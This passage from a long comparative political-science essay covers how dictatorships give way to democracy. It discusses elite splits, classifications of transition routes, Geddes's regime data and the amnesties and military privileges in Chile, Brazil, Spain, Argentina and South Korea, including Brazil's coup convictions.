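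Both camps claimed the supreme leader's support, but the hardliners made more use of crowds. In June, dozens of people in Mashhad protested against the talks. At Ali Khamenei's funeral, mourners greeted Jalili warmly and chanted "Death to the compromiser" at Pezeshkian. Hardliners also used nighttime rallies and their influence over state television, which cut away from speeches by Pezeshkian and Ghalibaf. The crowds were popular allies of a kind, but they were already loyal to the regime, and the hardliners used them to prevent concessions.

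The pragmatists may have been tolerant on social matters partly to win wider support. But the reporting from June to December does not describe either camp approaching the January protesters, jailed dissidents or opposition groups. Iran's split so far lacks this step, which Przeworski considered critical, though a secret approach could still come to light, as Golbery's meeting with the archbishop of São Paulo did in Brazil.

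### What was missing

| | Algeria, 1991–92 | Myanmar, 2015–21 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division in the armed forces | None visible among senior commanders | No senior commander broke ranks over the coup | None visible over repression |
| Moderate partner | The FFS, but it had few votes; the FIS was divided | The NLD | No organization that could speak for the protesters |
| Credible guarantees | None that the army believed | Strong, but did not secure the presidency | None under discussion |
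| Faction looking outside | Chadli and Hamrouche | Thein Sein for a time, and Shwe Mann | No sign of one |

Only the first row is the same in all three countries. Other recent uprisings also suggest that the unity of the security forces matters most. Carothers and Carrier found only one case in ten years in which mass protest overturned a substantially autocratic system, Bangladesh in 2024. The government killed an estimated 1,400 people, but within 35 days parts of the military, the courts and the bureaucracy had distanced themselves from it. The crowds were enormous, so the protests may well have caused that division, as protests probably did among South Korea's generals.

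The softliners' opening in Algeria created a powerful party that was not their ally. Chadli could weaken the FLN's old guard by letting the FIS compete, but he had no agreement with the FIS that might have reassured the officers. Suárez, by contrast, had won the Communists' acceptance of the monarchy before Spain's 1977 election.

Myanmar is the strongest evidence against the view that better guarantees would have solved the problem. The army had more formal protection than Pinochet left to Chile's armed forces, and the NLD could not remove that protection during its five years in government. But the guarantees depended on the army, which could also overthrow the government, and they did not protect the NLD. They also could not give the army's party the voters that reformers need in Przeworski's extrication game, and the 2020 election showed that it had few.

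## Who drove the transitions, and whether the route mattered

If dictatorships open because their rulers divide, the split should come before mass mobilization, or at least not result from it. The evidence is mixed among the countries covered so far that became democracies.

| Country | Who split | Who mobilized | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Franco's loyalists and reforming ministers | Strikers, above all in 1976 | The split, public by 1974 |
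| Portugal | Junior officers and the government, then the officers among themselves | Crowds, workers and farm workers, from the day of the coup | The split, inside the army |
| Brazil | President Geisel's circle and the security services | Opposition voters from 1974, metalworkers from 1978, crowds in 1984 | The split |
| Chile | Pinochet and the other commanders | Protesters from 1983, voters in 1988 | Mobilization, though the commanders had long guarded their powers against Pinochet |
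| South Korea | No visible factions, but some generals privately opposed martial law | Students, churches and office workers in 1987 | Mobilization |
| Taiwan | Reformers and conservatives in the KMT | Opposition politicians, then students in 1990 | Unclear |
| Poland | Jaruzelski's group and the party apparatus | Solidarity and the strikers of 1988 | Mobilization |
| Hungary | Reform communists and the party leadership | Crowds in March and June 1989 | The split, by 1987 |

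Taiwan's transition is hard to classify as driven by elites or by the opposition, because opposition politicians had been organizing since the 1970s, but Chiang Ching-kuo began work on reform before they founded a party. The order of events is also weak evidence of cause. Chile's protests came before the commanders broke with Pinochet, but his loss in the plebiscite caused the break.

### Naming the routes

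Political scientists have tried to identify who drove a transition by classifying its route, or mode. Juan Linz distinguished *reforma*, in which the people in power lead the change, from *ruptura*, in which the old regime collapses or its opponents overthrow it. Huntington renamed these transformation and replacement, and added transplacement, in which government and opposition carry out the transition together. Of 35 countries that democratized or substantially liberalized between 1974 and 1990, he classified 16 as transformations, 11 as transplacements and six as replacements. Foreign forces intervened in the other two, Grenada and Panama. Six of the 35, including Taiwan, were not yet democracies in 1990.

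Mainwaring also used three categories but sorted countries by how far the old rulers could dictate terms. In a transition through transaction, such as Spain's or Brazil's, the old rulers start the opening and remain decisive throughout. In a transition through regime defeat, such as Portugal's, they have little choice but to leave. He placed Peru and Uruguay in a middle category, extrication, because their military governments could impose some of the rules but could not organize a party that could compete in elections.

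Terry Karl and Philippe Schmitter classified transitions by whether elites or mass movements dominated and whether there was large-scale violence, according to Schmitter's later summary. A transition is a pact if elites compromise, an imposition if elites dictate the terms by force, a reform if mass movements act without much violence, and a revolution if they act with it. Linz uses "reform" in nearly the opposite sense, since his reformers are already in power.

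In *Modes of Transition and Democratization*, Munck and Leff (1997) still classify transitions by who pushes for change, but their second criterion is strategy instead of violence, ranging from accommodation to confrontation. Their grid therefore includes "reform from below," in which opponents who want to end a regime have to work within its rules.

| Country | Huntington | Mainwaring | Munck and Leff |
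|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Transformation | Transaction | – |
| Portugal | Replacement | Regime defeat | – |
| Brazil | Transformation | Transaction | Reform through transaction |
| Chile | Transformation | – | Reform from below |
| South Korea | Transplacement | – | – |
| Taiwan | Transformation, incomplete by 1990 | – | – |
| Poland | Transplacement | – | Reform through transaction |
| Hungary | Transformation | – | Reform through extrication |

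The sharpest disagreement is over Chile. Huntington defines a transformation as a transition in which the government took the lead in bringing about democracy. Munck and Leff agree that Chile's rulers controlled the process, perhaps more than in any other recent case, but point out that the demand for change came from groups the regime excluded and that Pinochet fought it.

Huntington puts Brazil and Poland in different categories, while Munck and Leff group them together, partly because they date the start of Brazil's transition differently. Munck and Leff treat the years before 1982 as only liberalization and start the transition with that year's elections. An account that starts in 1974 begins with Geisel opening the regime while the opposition was weak. After the 1982 elections, the rulers had to deal with opponents who controlled ten state governments, which looks much more like Poland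 in 1989.

The schemes differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. Huntington equates "extrication" with his own "transplacement", yet he classes Hungary as a transformation, while Munck and Leff use it as their example of extrication. Huntington also concedes that every historical case combined at least two types. Munck and Leff studied only seven countries, so reclassifying one or two could change a conclusion about which routes lead to lasting democracy.

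### Why armies give up power sooner than parties

In *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, Geddes (1999) proposed that the type of dictatorship determines whether a split at the top will end it. She collected data on 163 authoritarian regimes in 94 countries since 1946, leaving out monarchies and regimes that lasted less than three years. She sorted them into military, single-party, personalist and mixed types. In a personalist regime, one leader controls access to office, even if he is a military officer or has founded a party.

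Geddes argued that all dictatorships have factions, but that factions in an army have different reasons to stay together than factions in a party do. Most professional officers care most about the survival and unity of the armed forces. She modeled this as a game between a majority of officers who would rather stay in the barracks and a minority who would rather govern.

| | Minority intervenes | Minority stays in the barracks |
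|---|---|---|
| Majority intervenes | 4, 5 | 0, −10 |
| Majority stays in the barracks | 3, −20 | 5, 4 |

Each group of officers has a favorite outcome, but both care much more about making the same choice. A minority that acts alone risks dismissal, prison or execution. So if quarrels over policy or the succession threaten to divide a governing army, most officers will prefer to return to the barracks together, where they can continue their careers.

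Unlike military officers, party officials cannot return to the barracks when they leave government. In Geddes's game for single-party regimes, a rival faction gets 8 if all factions hold office, 5 if the party falls but the faction keeps some offices in opposition, 3 if the leader's faction shuts it out while the party still governs, and 0 if every faction is out of office. Leaders usually bring rivals in, and the rivals usually stay. But on these figures, a leader who excludes his rivals gives them a reason to let the party lose, since they would get more in opposition. James Soong's run against his old party in Taiwan in 2000 was a split of this kind.

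Personalist cliques behave much like parties, except that a faction outside the ruler's circle may face poverty, exile or death. Geddes found large differences between military, single-party and personalist regimes in how long they last and in how bad the economy was when they fell.

| | Military | Personalist | Single-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of regimes that had ended | 9 years | 15 years | 23 years |
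| Share of regimes still in place in 1998 | 11% | 16% | 50% |
| Average share that ended in each five-year period | 35% | 20% | 8% |
| Change in income per head the year before the end | +0.4% | −0.5% | About −4% |

Transitions from military rule also led to democracy more often than transitions from personalist rule. Of the military transitions, 31 percent led to stable democracy and another 43 percent to democracies that were short-lived, unstable or exclusionary. Only 16 percent of personalist breakdowns led to stable democracy, and 49 percent led to a new dictatorship. Countries under military rule were richer on average, but the difference in outcomes remained statistically significant when Geddes controlled for economic development.

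On Geddes's account, O'Donnell and Schmitter's rule that transitions begin with splits applies mainly to military regimes, which dominated the Latin American cases they knew best. She cites Michael Bratton and Nicolas van de Walle's study of 42 African countries, where transitions more often began from below and rulers resisted for as long as they could. Brazil fits her account of officers well. Portugal fits her account of personalist regimes. She counts Salazar's as one of only four, out of 51, that lasted long after their founder's rule, and it ended in a coup, the most common ending for the type. Poland and Hungary are less useful tests because her duration figures exclude regimes that foreign force kept in power.

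Geddes's data show when dictatorships fell and what replaced them, but not whether a split came first each time, so they support the game-theory models only indirectly. Ruling parties also give jobs and education to ambitious people from poor families, as she notes, and that alone might explain why the parties last.

### How much protest explains

Mass unrest is so common before democratization that any explanation has to address it. Treisman found that historical accounts mention popular mobilization in 75 to 81 percent of his cases, depending on how one defines democratization. Haggard and Kaufman looked more narrowly for distributive conflict, in which poorer groups mobilize against elites over income and wealth. Treisman reports that they found it in about half of the 78 transitions between 1980 and 2008 that they studied.

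No simple explanation fits their result well. Pressure for redistribution cannot explain the half of transitions that occurred without conflict over it, and elite bargaining seems an incomplete account of the other half. Even in that other half, the conflict may not have caused the transition.

Treisman looked for the whole sequence that Acemoglu and Robinson describe, in which the poor threaten revolution and the rich give them the vote as a lasting promise of redistribution. He judged that South Africa in 1994 was the only case where this very probably happened, and that it probably happened in another 4 to 6 percent of cases. He counts South Korea among the probable cases, although the crowds there in June 1987 mainly wanted to choose their president. Elsewhere, revolutionaries often removed the old elite before it had conceded anything, or the unrest was about a lost war or a stolen election.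 Some rulers offered political rights to avoid redistribution. Poland's communists, for example, hoped that bringing in Solidarity would win support for painful measures such as price rises.

Scholars of labor such as Ruth Berins Collier and James Mahoney have argued, from cases in South America and southern Europe, that protest affects how far an opening goes. Geddes accepts that protest may have pushed democratization farther and faster than rulers intended, but she holds that it did not start the opening in most of Latin America, and Brazil's strikes are consistent with both points.

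Elisabeth Wood gave mass action a larger role in *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000), a study of El Salvador and South Africa. She argued that years of insurgency reduced the returns economic elites could expect from the old order, until compromise served them better than more repression. If she is right, the insurgents helped create the softliners they later bargained with.

Mainwaring describes a sequence that makes it harder to judge whether elites or masses drove a transition. Rulers may quarrel over something unrelated to democracy, such as whether to open the economy to foreign competition. The quarrel gives their opponents room to mobilize, and some of the rulers come to favor liberalization only after that, to limit their losses. He thought Argentina's experience between 1969 and 1973 suggested that this can happen. Such a transition would be elite-led if the split is dated from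 the first quarrel, but mass-led if it is dated from the first appearance of softliners.

### Transitions by mistake

Treisman argues that most democracies arose from rulers' mistakes. To support this, he began with 294 episodes between 1800 and 2015 that met at least one of six definitions of democratization, and dropped 27 that matched no identifiable reform. He wrote a synopsis of each remaining episode, using more than 2,000 sources in all. He then rated on a five-point scale how well the evidence fitted each theory of deliberate choice and whether rulers' mistakes had contributed.

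He defines a mistake as a choice that was worse for the ruler than some other feasible choice, given the real odds at the time. This covers a ruler who reasons perfectly from false information, but not one who makes a sensible bet and loses.

Mistakes by rulers probably or very probably contributed to democratization in 66 to 85 percent of cases, depending on how democratization is defined. At least one theory of deliberate choice fitted 24 to 36 percent of cases, most often the theory that democracy is a compromise between deadlocked groups. The two groups of cases overlap because a ruler can make a mistake and then bargain, as Pinochet did when he lost his plebiscite and then negotiated over the constitution. Only 5 to 11 percent of cases involved deliberate choice without any mistake by the ruler.

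In 26 to 36 percent of cases, rulers alienated the army or security services when they could have avoided it, and in 10 to 19 percent they split their civilian supporters. These mistakes helped cause the division that O'Donnell and Schmitter, in their softliner theory, place at the beginning of a transition. Among the other mistakes, violent repression inflamed the opposition in 21 to 31 percent of cases, and rulers mishandled an election or referendum in 21 to 29 percent.

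These ratings are Treisman's own judgments, and many require imagining whether another course would have kept the regime in place longer. His strongest defense of them is that about three-quarters of the rulers who erred made at least two mistakes, so a reader can reject one alleged mistake per ruler and still accept most of the classifications.

A more serious difficulty is that dictators who survive also make mistakes. If three-quarters of them alienated their officers or mishandled a protest in any given decade, mistakes would be as common where dictatorship lasted as where it ended, and would not explain why some dictatorships ended and others did not. Treisman makes no general causal claim, because he examined only cases of democratization.

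### Must radicals be restrained?

Many early writers on these transitions thought democracy was safest when elites negotiated it and kept mass movements at a distance, because radicals who threatened property would give hardliners a reason to reverse the opening. McFaul (2002), in *The Fourth Wave of Democracy and Dictatorship*, quotes Karl's 1990 statement that no stable democracy had followed a transition in which mass actors gained control, even briefly, over the traditional ruling classes. Karl and Schmitter considered pacts and impositions the most successful routes because the old rulers kept some control, according to Welsh (1994), though they warned that Eastern Europe might turn out differently.

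Portugal was already a difficult case for this view. In her 1997 article "Myths of Moderation", Nancy Bermeo used Portugal, Spain and other cases to argue that democracy can arrive while strikes and even political violence continue. In her account, elites can tolerate much disorder if they expect extremists to lose elections. Portugal's Communists, for example, did poorly in the 1975 election despite the occupations of farms and firms.

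McFaul studied the 28 states that emerged from European and Soviet communism. He measured the balance of power by the first legislative elections of the transition, mostly held between 1989 and 1992, and treated a side as dominant if it won more than 60 percent. He compared this balance with Freedom House's ratings of the same countries in 2000.

O'Donnell and Schmitter expected democracy to come from stalemate, because neither side could then impose its will. McFaul found almost the reverse. Where anticommunists won decisively, as in Czechoslovakia and the Baltic republics, they imposed democracy after openly confronting the old regime. Communists who remained dominant in Belarus and most of Central Asia built new dictatorships. A roughly even balance of power led to something close to a pact in Moldova, but also to a fragile partial democracy in Russia and civil war in Tajikistan. McFaul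 argues that evenly matched opponents may compromise, but each may also believe it can win.

This is good evidence that mass confrontation need not ruin a new democracy, but weaker evidence that it helps, because many of the successful countries were also close to Western Europe. McFaul himself adds proximity to the West and border disputes to explain the exceptions. In Georgia, anticommunists won by a landslide, but the country became only a partial democracy.

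He also reclassifies Poland and Hungary, usually the leading examples of negotiated transition from communism, as cases of democracy imposed from below, because the concessions the communists had won from the opposition soon unraveled. But he measures the balance of power by elections the communists had agreed to hold, so his classification leaves out the bargaining that produced those elections. As he acknowledges, neither side in Poland knew how strong it was when the talks began.

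In *Getting to Democracy* (1991), Karl asked a workshop in Washington whether the new democracies would endure. Mohammad Ali Kadivar tested mobilization's effect on durability in *Mass Mobilization and the Durability of New Democracies* (2018), a statistical study of 112 new democracies in 80 countries. The longer the mobilization before the transition, the more likely the democracy was to survive. He argued that people who sustain an unarmed campaign for years have to build organizations, which can later supply leaders to the government and hold it in check. His finding contradicts the older advice to keep the masses out of transitions. But long campaigns are easier to sustain where unions, churches and associations are already strong, and that existing strength may explain part of the effect.

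### What the route leaves behind

A democracy can survive and still be shaped by how it began. Schmitter writes of "birth defects", hurried arrangements from the transition that may become constitutional rules. Munck and Leff suggest that the route out of authoritarian rule affects which elites compete afterward, which rules they adopt, and whether powerful groups accept those rules.

They develop the argument best by comparing Chile with Brazil. Chile's right resisted democratization and secured open restrictions on elected governments, but facing such an opponent kept the democratic parties united. In Brazil, many of the dictatorship's politicians joined the winning side. The new regime faced no comparable restrictions, but the main opposition party, the PMDB, lost much of its identity. In the assembly elected in 1986 to write a constitution, former supporters of military rule outnumbered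 the PMDB's original leaders.

That assembly rejected a parliamentary system and kept rules that encouraged small parties. Nineteen parties held seats in the lower house by 1990, and presidents could seldom count on a majority. Munck and Leff call this combination a direct legacy of the transition. However, Brazil already had a powerful president and many parties before the 1964 coup, so the transition may have preserved an old problem instead of creating one.

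The word "pact" covers agreements with very different effects. Linz and Stepan distinguish pacts that set an early date for free elections from pacts that limit democracy for a time. Hungary's agreement of September 1989 was largely the first kind, while Poland's, with its reserved seats, was the second. Researchers who group the two kinds together may find no effect because they have averaged two opposite ones.

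The route seems to have had less influence on survival. Schmitter later found that none of the southern European and Latin American countries in his project had suddenly returned to autocracy, though they had left dictatorship in quite different ways. Hungary is the only country in the table that opens this section that later became a hybrid regime, and it had negotiated its transition peacefully and held fully free elections at the start. Its decline began 20 years after the transition under an elected government, so the events of 1989 are unlikely to be the main cause.

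### The transitions that scholars don't see

Much of the research on routes compares successful transitions with one another. Geddes gives an example of how this misleads. In 1971, Hondurans agreed on a pact modeled on Colombia's National Front, but a coup overthrew it the next year. Scholars have paid much more attention to Colombia's pact, which lasted.

Suppose that politicians in 20 countries sign pacts and those in 40 others do not, and that half the new democracies in each group collapse within a few years. Pacts then make no difference to survival. But if failed pacts are soon forgotten, a researcher will know only of the ten pacts in democracies that survived, and will conclude that pacts are remarkably reliable.

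Including the failures removes this bias, but countries still do not take their routes at random. A pact requires parties whose leaders can keep promises and control their factions. Geddes suggests that such conditions may explain both the pact and the later stability. Similarly, a ruler who keeps substantial popular support can manage an opening more easily, and his supporters may have less to fear from the resulting democracy.

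The kinds of failure a study needs to include depend on its question. Kadivar's sample contains only countries that became democracies, which suits a study of how long democracy lasts. But it cannot show whether protest brings democracy, because it leaves out movements that soldiers crushed, such as Iran's in January 2026.

Geddes studied a broader set of cases, the 85 authoritarian regimes that ended between 1974 and the late 1990s. She found that 30 gave way to democracies that were still in place and 34 to new dictatorships. But her data do not show how often rulers split in dictatorships that survived, so even they cannot fully test the softliner theory.

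## Amnesties and military privileges as the price of leaving power

A dictator's successors can promise not to prosecute him if he gives up power, but once they command the police and appoint the judges, he can't force them to keep the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A bargain that would benefit both sides fails because one side has to act first and can't trust the other to do its part later.

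Sutter (1995), in *Settling Old Scores*, studied this problem as a question of punishment after exit. He started from the premise that a regime's supporters and opponents can both gain from a peaceful opening. A simple game with invented payoffs shows the logic. If the rulers stay, they get 2 and the opposition gets 1. If they leave, the opposition chooses whether to punish them. Sparing them gives each side 3, while punishing them gives the opposition 4 and the rulers 0. The rulers foresee that the opposition would punish them, so they stay, although both sides would be better off if the rulers left and were spared.

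An army can escape this trap because it keeps its weapons. Suppose prosecutions would provoke a coup that succeeds with probability *c* and leaves the opposition with 0. Punishment is then worth 4(1 − *c*), which is less than 3 if *c* is above 0.25, so the army can protect itself even if a coup would probably fail. But this protection can disappear as the threat of a coup fades. If *c* falls to 0.1 a decade later, punishment is worth 3.6 and the promise is no longer safe.

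Poland's and Hungary's communists had no such threat to rely on after 1989, yet the former opposition at first largely left them alone. Nalepa (2010), in *Captured Commitments*, attributes this restraint to the informers the communists had recruited inside the opposition. The opposition's leaders did not know how many there were. Lustration, the screening of officials for links to the secret police, was the obvious way to punish former communists, but it might also expose the opposition's own members.

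Suppose a new governing party gains 2 from opening the files if its ranks are clean and loses 3 if they contain informers. If it puts the chance of informers at *i*, opening the files has an expected value of 2 − 5*i*, so it keeps its promise to leave them closed whenever *i* is above 40 percent. The communists are therefore protected even if they recruited few informers, as long as their opponents fear they recruited many. This protection weakens over time because newer parties with few former dissidents have less to fear from the files. Hungary passed a lustration law in 1994 and Poland in 1997.

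### Three amnesties

Chile, Brazil and Spain all passed amnesties that protected the old regime's agents, but for different reasons.

| | Chile, 1978 | Brazil, 1979 | Spain, 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who passed it | The junta, by decree | A Congress with a government majority | A freely elected parliament |
| Who wanted it | The regime, for its own agents | Opposition campaigners, for prisoners and exiles; the government, for its agents too | The left and regional nationalists, for political prisoners |
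| Main period covered | September 1973 to March 1978 | September 1961 to August 1979 | Up to December 1976, and later for some acts |
| What courts did later | Stopped applying it to the worst crimes | Upheld it in 2010 | Treated it as a bar to prosecution |
| What legislatures did later | Left it in force | Reaffirmed it in 1985 | In 2022, told courts to read it in line with international law |

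Chile's amnesty decree covered murder and the kidnapping of adults but excluded fraud and drunk driving. It also benefited some leftists convicted by military courts. Under American pressure, the junta excluded the Letelier assassination from the amnesty. In 1995, Chile's Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Manuel Contreras, the former head of the secret police, for ordering the killing.

The decree otherwise stood until the late 1990s, when Chilean judges reasoned that a prisoner who had disappeared was still legally a kidnapping victim until someone established his fate, so the crime had not ended by March 1978 and the amnesty did not apply. After the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against the amnesty in 2006, Chile's Supreme Court held that it could not cover crimes against humanity. Contreras died in 2015 while serving sentences that totaled more than 500 years. British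 police arrested Pinochet in London in 1998 at a Spanish judge's request, but he died in 2006 without a conviction.

In Brazil, prisoners' families and exiles campaigned for a "broad, general and unrestricted" amnesty. The government's law covered political crimes and crimes "connected" with them, wording that protected torturers without naming them. It left out people already convicted of terrorism, robbery or kidnapping, and an amendment to include them failed by 206 votes to 201. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the law as part of a negotiated transition and ruled that only Congress could revise it.

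The Inter-American Court disagreed that same year in a case about some 70 people the army had made disappear while crushing a guerrilla movement in the Araguaia region. In *Anistia, prescrição e crimes permanentes na ditadura militar brasileira*, Abade and Azevedo (2026) trace two further rulings against Brazil, one in 2018 over Vladimir Herzog's death and one in 2025 over the torture and killing of the militant Eduardo Leite.

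Brazil's Supreme Court is now considering the argument that worked in Chile. Justice Dino, who is in charge of the case, argues in his opinion, *Recurso Extraordinário com Agravo 1.501.674 Pará*, that the amnesty cannot cover kidnapping or the hiding of a corpse if the crime continued after August 1979. Otherwise, he argues, the law would have pardoned crimes that had not yet been committed. The case was still pending in April 2026. The federal prosecution service lists three related cases before the court and calls Brazil's transitional justice unfinished (Ministério Público Federal, 2026).

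The Spanish opposition pressed harder for an amnesty than Franco's old officials did. It wanted the remaining political prisoners released, including members of ETA, and it accepted clauses that also covered officials and police. The lower house passed the amnesty law by 296 votes to 2, with Alianza Popular abstaining. In 2012 the Supreme Court acquitted Judge Baltasar Garzón of abusing his office by investigating Franco's crimes, but held that he should not have opened the case. In 2021 the Constitutional Court rejected an appeal from a former miners' leader who said Franco's police had tortured him.

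None of these amnesties was simply a concession made in exchange for leaving power. Pinochet's junta issued its decree ten years before the plebiscite, when it had no intention of leaving, and Spain's parliament passed its law after Franco's Cortes had already voted to abolish itself. Brazil's amnesty comes closest to an exchange, but the generals governed for more than five years afterward. The amnesties may still have made it easier for officers to accept the later steps of the transitions.

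### Military prerogatives in Brazil and Chile

An amnesty protects officers from punishment for past acts, while reserved prerogatives let them keep influencing government decisions. Stepan listed 11 such prerogatives and rated each as low, moderate or high. They include a constitutional role in politics, seats in the cabinet, and control of intelligence, the police, promotions and military courts. He assessed open conflict between the military and the government separately, because a government that never challenges its officers may avoid conflict but have little control over them. His main example was Brazil under Sarney.

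His list also helps to compare Brazil with Chile, which had not yet left military rule when he published it in 1988.

| Prerogative | Brazil after 1985 | Chile after 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional role | The 1988 constitution lets any branch of government call on the armed forces to keep "law and order" | The armed forces guaranteed the institutional order until 2005 |
| Cabinet | Six officers at first; a single defense ministry since 1999, headed by civilians except from 2018 to 2022, when army generals ran it | A civilian defense minister from the start |
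| Choice of commanders | The president could dismiss them | The president could not dismiss them alone until 2005 |
| Intelligence | Officers ran the SNI until the president abolished it in 1990 | The secret police closed in 1990, but many of its staff moved to the army |
| Budget | Congress could cut it | The law set a minimum, and the military received a tenth of the state copper company's export revenue until a 2019 repeal |

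Brazil's officers were closer to the president and so had more extensive privileges at first, but most of these depended on his goodwill, and a later president could remove them by ordinary means. Chile's officers had little part in daily government, but their privileges were harder to remove because they had much stronger legal protection.

Seats in the legislature, which Stepan's list omits, were among the Chilean right's most valuable guarantees. The National Security Council chose four of the nine appointed senators from among retired commanders, the Supreme Court chose three, and the president chose two. The first nine took their seats under Pinochet's arrangements. Aylwin's opposition coalition had won 22 of the 38 elected seats in 1989, but the appointees gave the right and its allies 25 of the 47 votes, so the coalition could not pass even ordinary laws through the Senate without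 votes from the other side.

Pinochet also used his protected command in December 1990, when he confined the army to barracks on alert, and in May 1993, when soldiers in combat dress gathered near the presidential palace. Both times, officials were investigating army payments to his son. He gave up the command in March 1998 and took a lifetime Senate seat, which the constitution guaranteed to former presidents who had served at least six years.

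A 2005 reform abolished the appointed and lifetime Senate seats, let the president dismiss the commanders and reduced the National Security Council to an advisory role. The right agreed partly because the seats no longer reliably favored it. After 15 years of center-left presidents, the next appointees would probably have favored the center-left. Pinochet's arrest and the 2004 discovery of his secret accounts at an American bank had also made him a political liability.

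### Argentina and South Korea

Argentina's junta had much less to bargain with after Britain defeated it in the Falklands in 1982. It gave its own members an amnesty weeks before the election of October 1983. The Peronist candidate suggested that the amnesty would be legally hard to undo, but Raúl Alfonsín promised to annul it and won. Congress annulled the amnesty in December. In 1985 a civilian court convicted five of the nine commanders from the first three juntas and sentenced two of them, Jorge Videla and Emilio Massera, to life in prison.

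As prosecutors moved on to lower ranks, officers who still commanded troops resisted. In December 1986 Argentina's Congress set a deadline for new charges, and after a revolt at Easter 1987 it exempted most officers who had followed orders. President Carlos Menem then pardoned the commanders. Through mutiny, the defeated army had won the protection it had been unable to negotiate. But Congress annulled both laws in 2003, and the Supreme Court struck them down in 2005. Courts have since convicted more than a thousand people.

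South Korea's former presidents, Chun and Roh, relied on a political alliance for protection. In 1990 Roh merged his party with Kim Young-sam's, and Kim won the presidency in 1992 as the merged party's candidate. Kim then removed the Hana faction's officers from the main commands. In July 1995 prosecutors still declined to charge Chun and Roh, reasoning that courts could not judge a successful coup. That autumn Roh admitted to a huge secret fund, public anger grew, and Kim backed a special law that allowed prosecution.

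A court sentenced Chun to death and Roh to 22 and a half years in 1996, and an appeals court reduced the sentences to life and 17 years. President Kim Young-sam pardoned both in December 1997 with the agreement of Kim Dae-jung, the president-elect. Kim Young-sam had broken up the officers' network before he risked the trials, as the game would predict. In Argentina, where Alfonsín could not be sure of the troops' loyalty, trials led to mutinies.

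### Constitutions written by departing rulers

Property owners may want protection as much as officers do, and a constitution can protect them for longer than an amnesty can. In *Gaming Democracy*, Albertus and Menaldo (2013) tested whether such protection affects redistribution, using three measures of redistribution and data on countries around the world from 1972 to 2008. They also used instrumental variables to try to separate the effect of democracy from that of other causes that affect both democracy and redistribution.

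They found that democracy went with more redistribution only where elites had been politically weak during the transition, for example because of revolutionary pressure. Redistribution was also greater where a democracy wrote its own constitution instead of inheriting one from the outgoing elites. This would help explain why the new democracies threatened the wealthy less than Schmitter had expected.

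Departing rulers have many constitutional tools for protecting themselves after they leave power. Albertus and Menaldo's *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, which uses data going back to 1800, lists electoral systems, appointed legislators, legal immunities, the design of constitutional courts, and supermajority requirements for amendments. Chile's constitution used all of them. Chileans have amended it many times, but they rejected complete replacements in 2022 and 2023.

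The statistical result is good evidence that the kind of transition matters but weaker evidence that the constitution itself does, because elites strong enough to write the rules may also be strong enough to resist taxes under any rules. Constitutions are also hard to classify by author. In Brazil, for example, many former supporters of the dictatorship sat in the elected assembly that wrote the 1988 constitution.

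### Safe exits or lasting impunity

O'Donnell and Schmitter described the choice between burying the past and confronting it as one "of immense difficulty", and Hayner notes in *Confronting Past Crimes* that they had no satisfactory answer. Defenders of guarantees can cite Chile in 1988, where the commanders knew they would keep their posts and their amnesty if they accepted defeat. Argentina's mutinies also show that officers elsewhere might well have fought prosecution, with better chances of success. But Argentina's generals left without any guarantee they could count on, because they were too weak to stay. Guarantees probably mattered most where an army could have held on to power, but such armies were also best placed to demand more than they needed.

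Prosecution has also become more common than early writers expected. *New Findings on Transitional Justice in Emerging Democracies* counts seventy post-authoritarian governments that have used trials, truth commissions, amnesties or other forms of transitional justice since 1974. Many guarantees only delayed justice, sometimes until the main culprits were dead. Delay is better for victims than permanent impunity, but a ruler considering leaving power today can see what happened to Contreras and Chun and has less reason to trust an amnesty.

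Brazil provides the most recent evidence on whether guarantees leave the military with too much influence. In September 2025 the Supreme Court convicted former president Jair Bolsonaro, a retired army captain, of plotting a coup after he lost the 2022 election, and sentenced him to 27 years in prison. It also convicted three army generals and Admiral Almir Garnier. Critics of the 1979 amnesty trace the plot directly to the dictatorship. One of the generals, Augusto Heleno, had been an aide to Sílvio Frota, the hardline army minister whom Geisel dismissed in 1977. Bolsonaro had publicly praised a former head of São Paulo's DOI-CODI, whom the amnesty had protected. Bolsonaro's supporters claimed that the constitution's "law and order" clause let the armed forces settle disputes between branches of government, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in 2024.

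But the plot failed largely because senior officers would not join it. The commanders of the army and air force testified that Bolsonaro had shown them plans for emergency powers and that they had refused. *Brazil Navy Ex-Chief Gets 24 Years for Coup Plot* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Garnier, the only service chief convicted in the case, was sentenced to 24 years after the court found he had offered his support. The officers who refused had spent their careers under the same amnesty as the plotters, so the amnesty alone cannot explain who plotted.

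Spain never tried Franco's torturers, but it imprisoned the leaders of the 1981 coup attempt, and its army has not seriously threatened an elected government since. Spain's officers had an amnesty but few reserved prerogatives, while Brazil's had an amnesty and many prerogatives. The difference suggests that prerogatives do more than amnesties to keep an army in politics, though membership in NATO and the European Community also changed Spain's army.

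Some of the old privileges still protect Brazil's convicted officers. A military court in which officers hold ten of the 15 seats must decide whether they lose their ranks, and it may not rule until 2027 (Imirante, *STM deve julgar perda de patente de Bolsonaro e generais em 2027*, 2026). Some of its judges were expected to re-examine the evidence so that Heleno and another general could keep their ranks, according to Bahia Notícias' *Ala de tribunal militar deve rever provas do STF para manter patente*. The convicted four-star officers were still being paid up to 39,800 reais a month (Rabioglio, *Generais condenados por golpe continuam recebendo até R$ 39,8 mil por mês*, 2026).

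Civilian politicians may do more than officers to shorten the sentences. Congress passed a law in 2026 that changes how courts calculate sentences for coup plotting. It could also help more than 450 people jailed after Bolsonaro's supporters stormed government buildings in January 2023, according to ABC News' *Brazil Supreme Court reviews law that would reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's sentence* (2026). By December 6 a majority of the Supreme Court had voted to uphold the law, The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law* (2026) reported, though it was unclear how much it would shorten Bolsonaro's sentence. Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who oversaw the trial, considers even a partial pardon for the coup attempt unconstitutional, InfoMoney's *Moraes diz que eventuais decretos de anistia sobre 8 de Janeiro* (2026) reported. In 1979, no court could set such a limit on the generals'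 own amnesty.

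## What popular allies gave softliners, and whether AI could replace them

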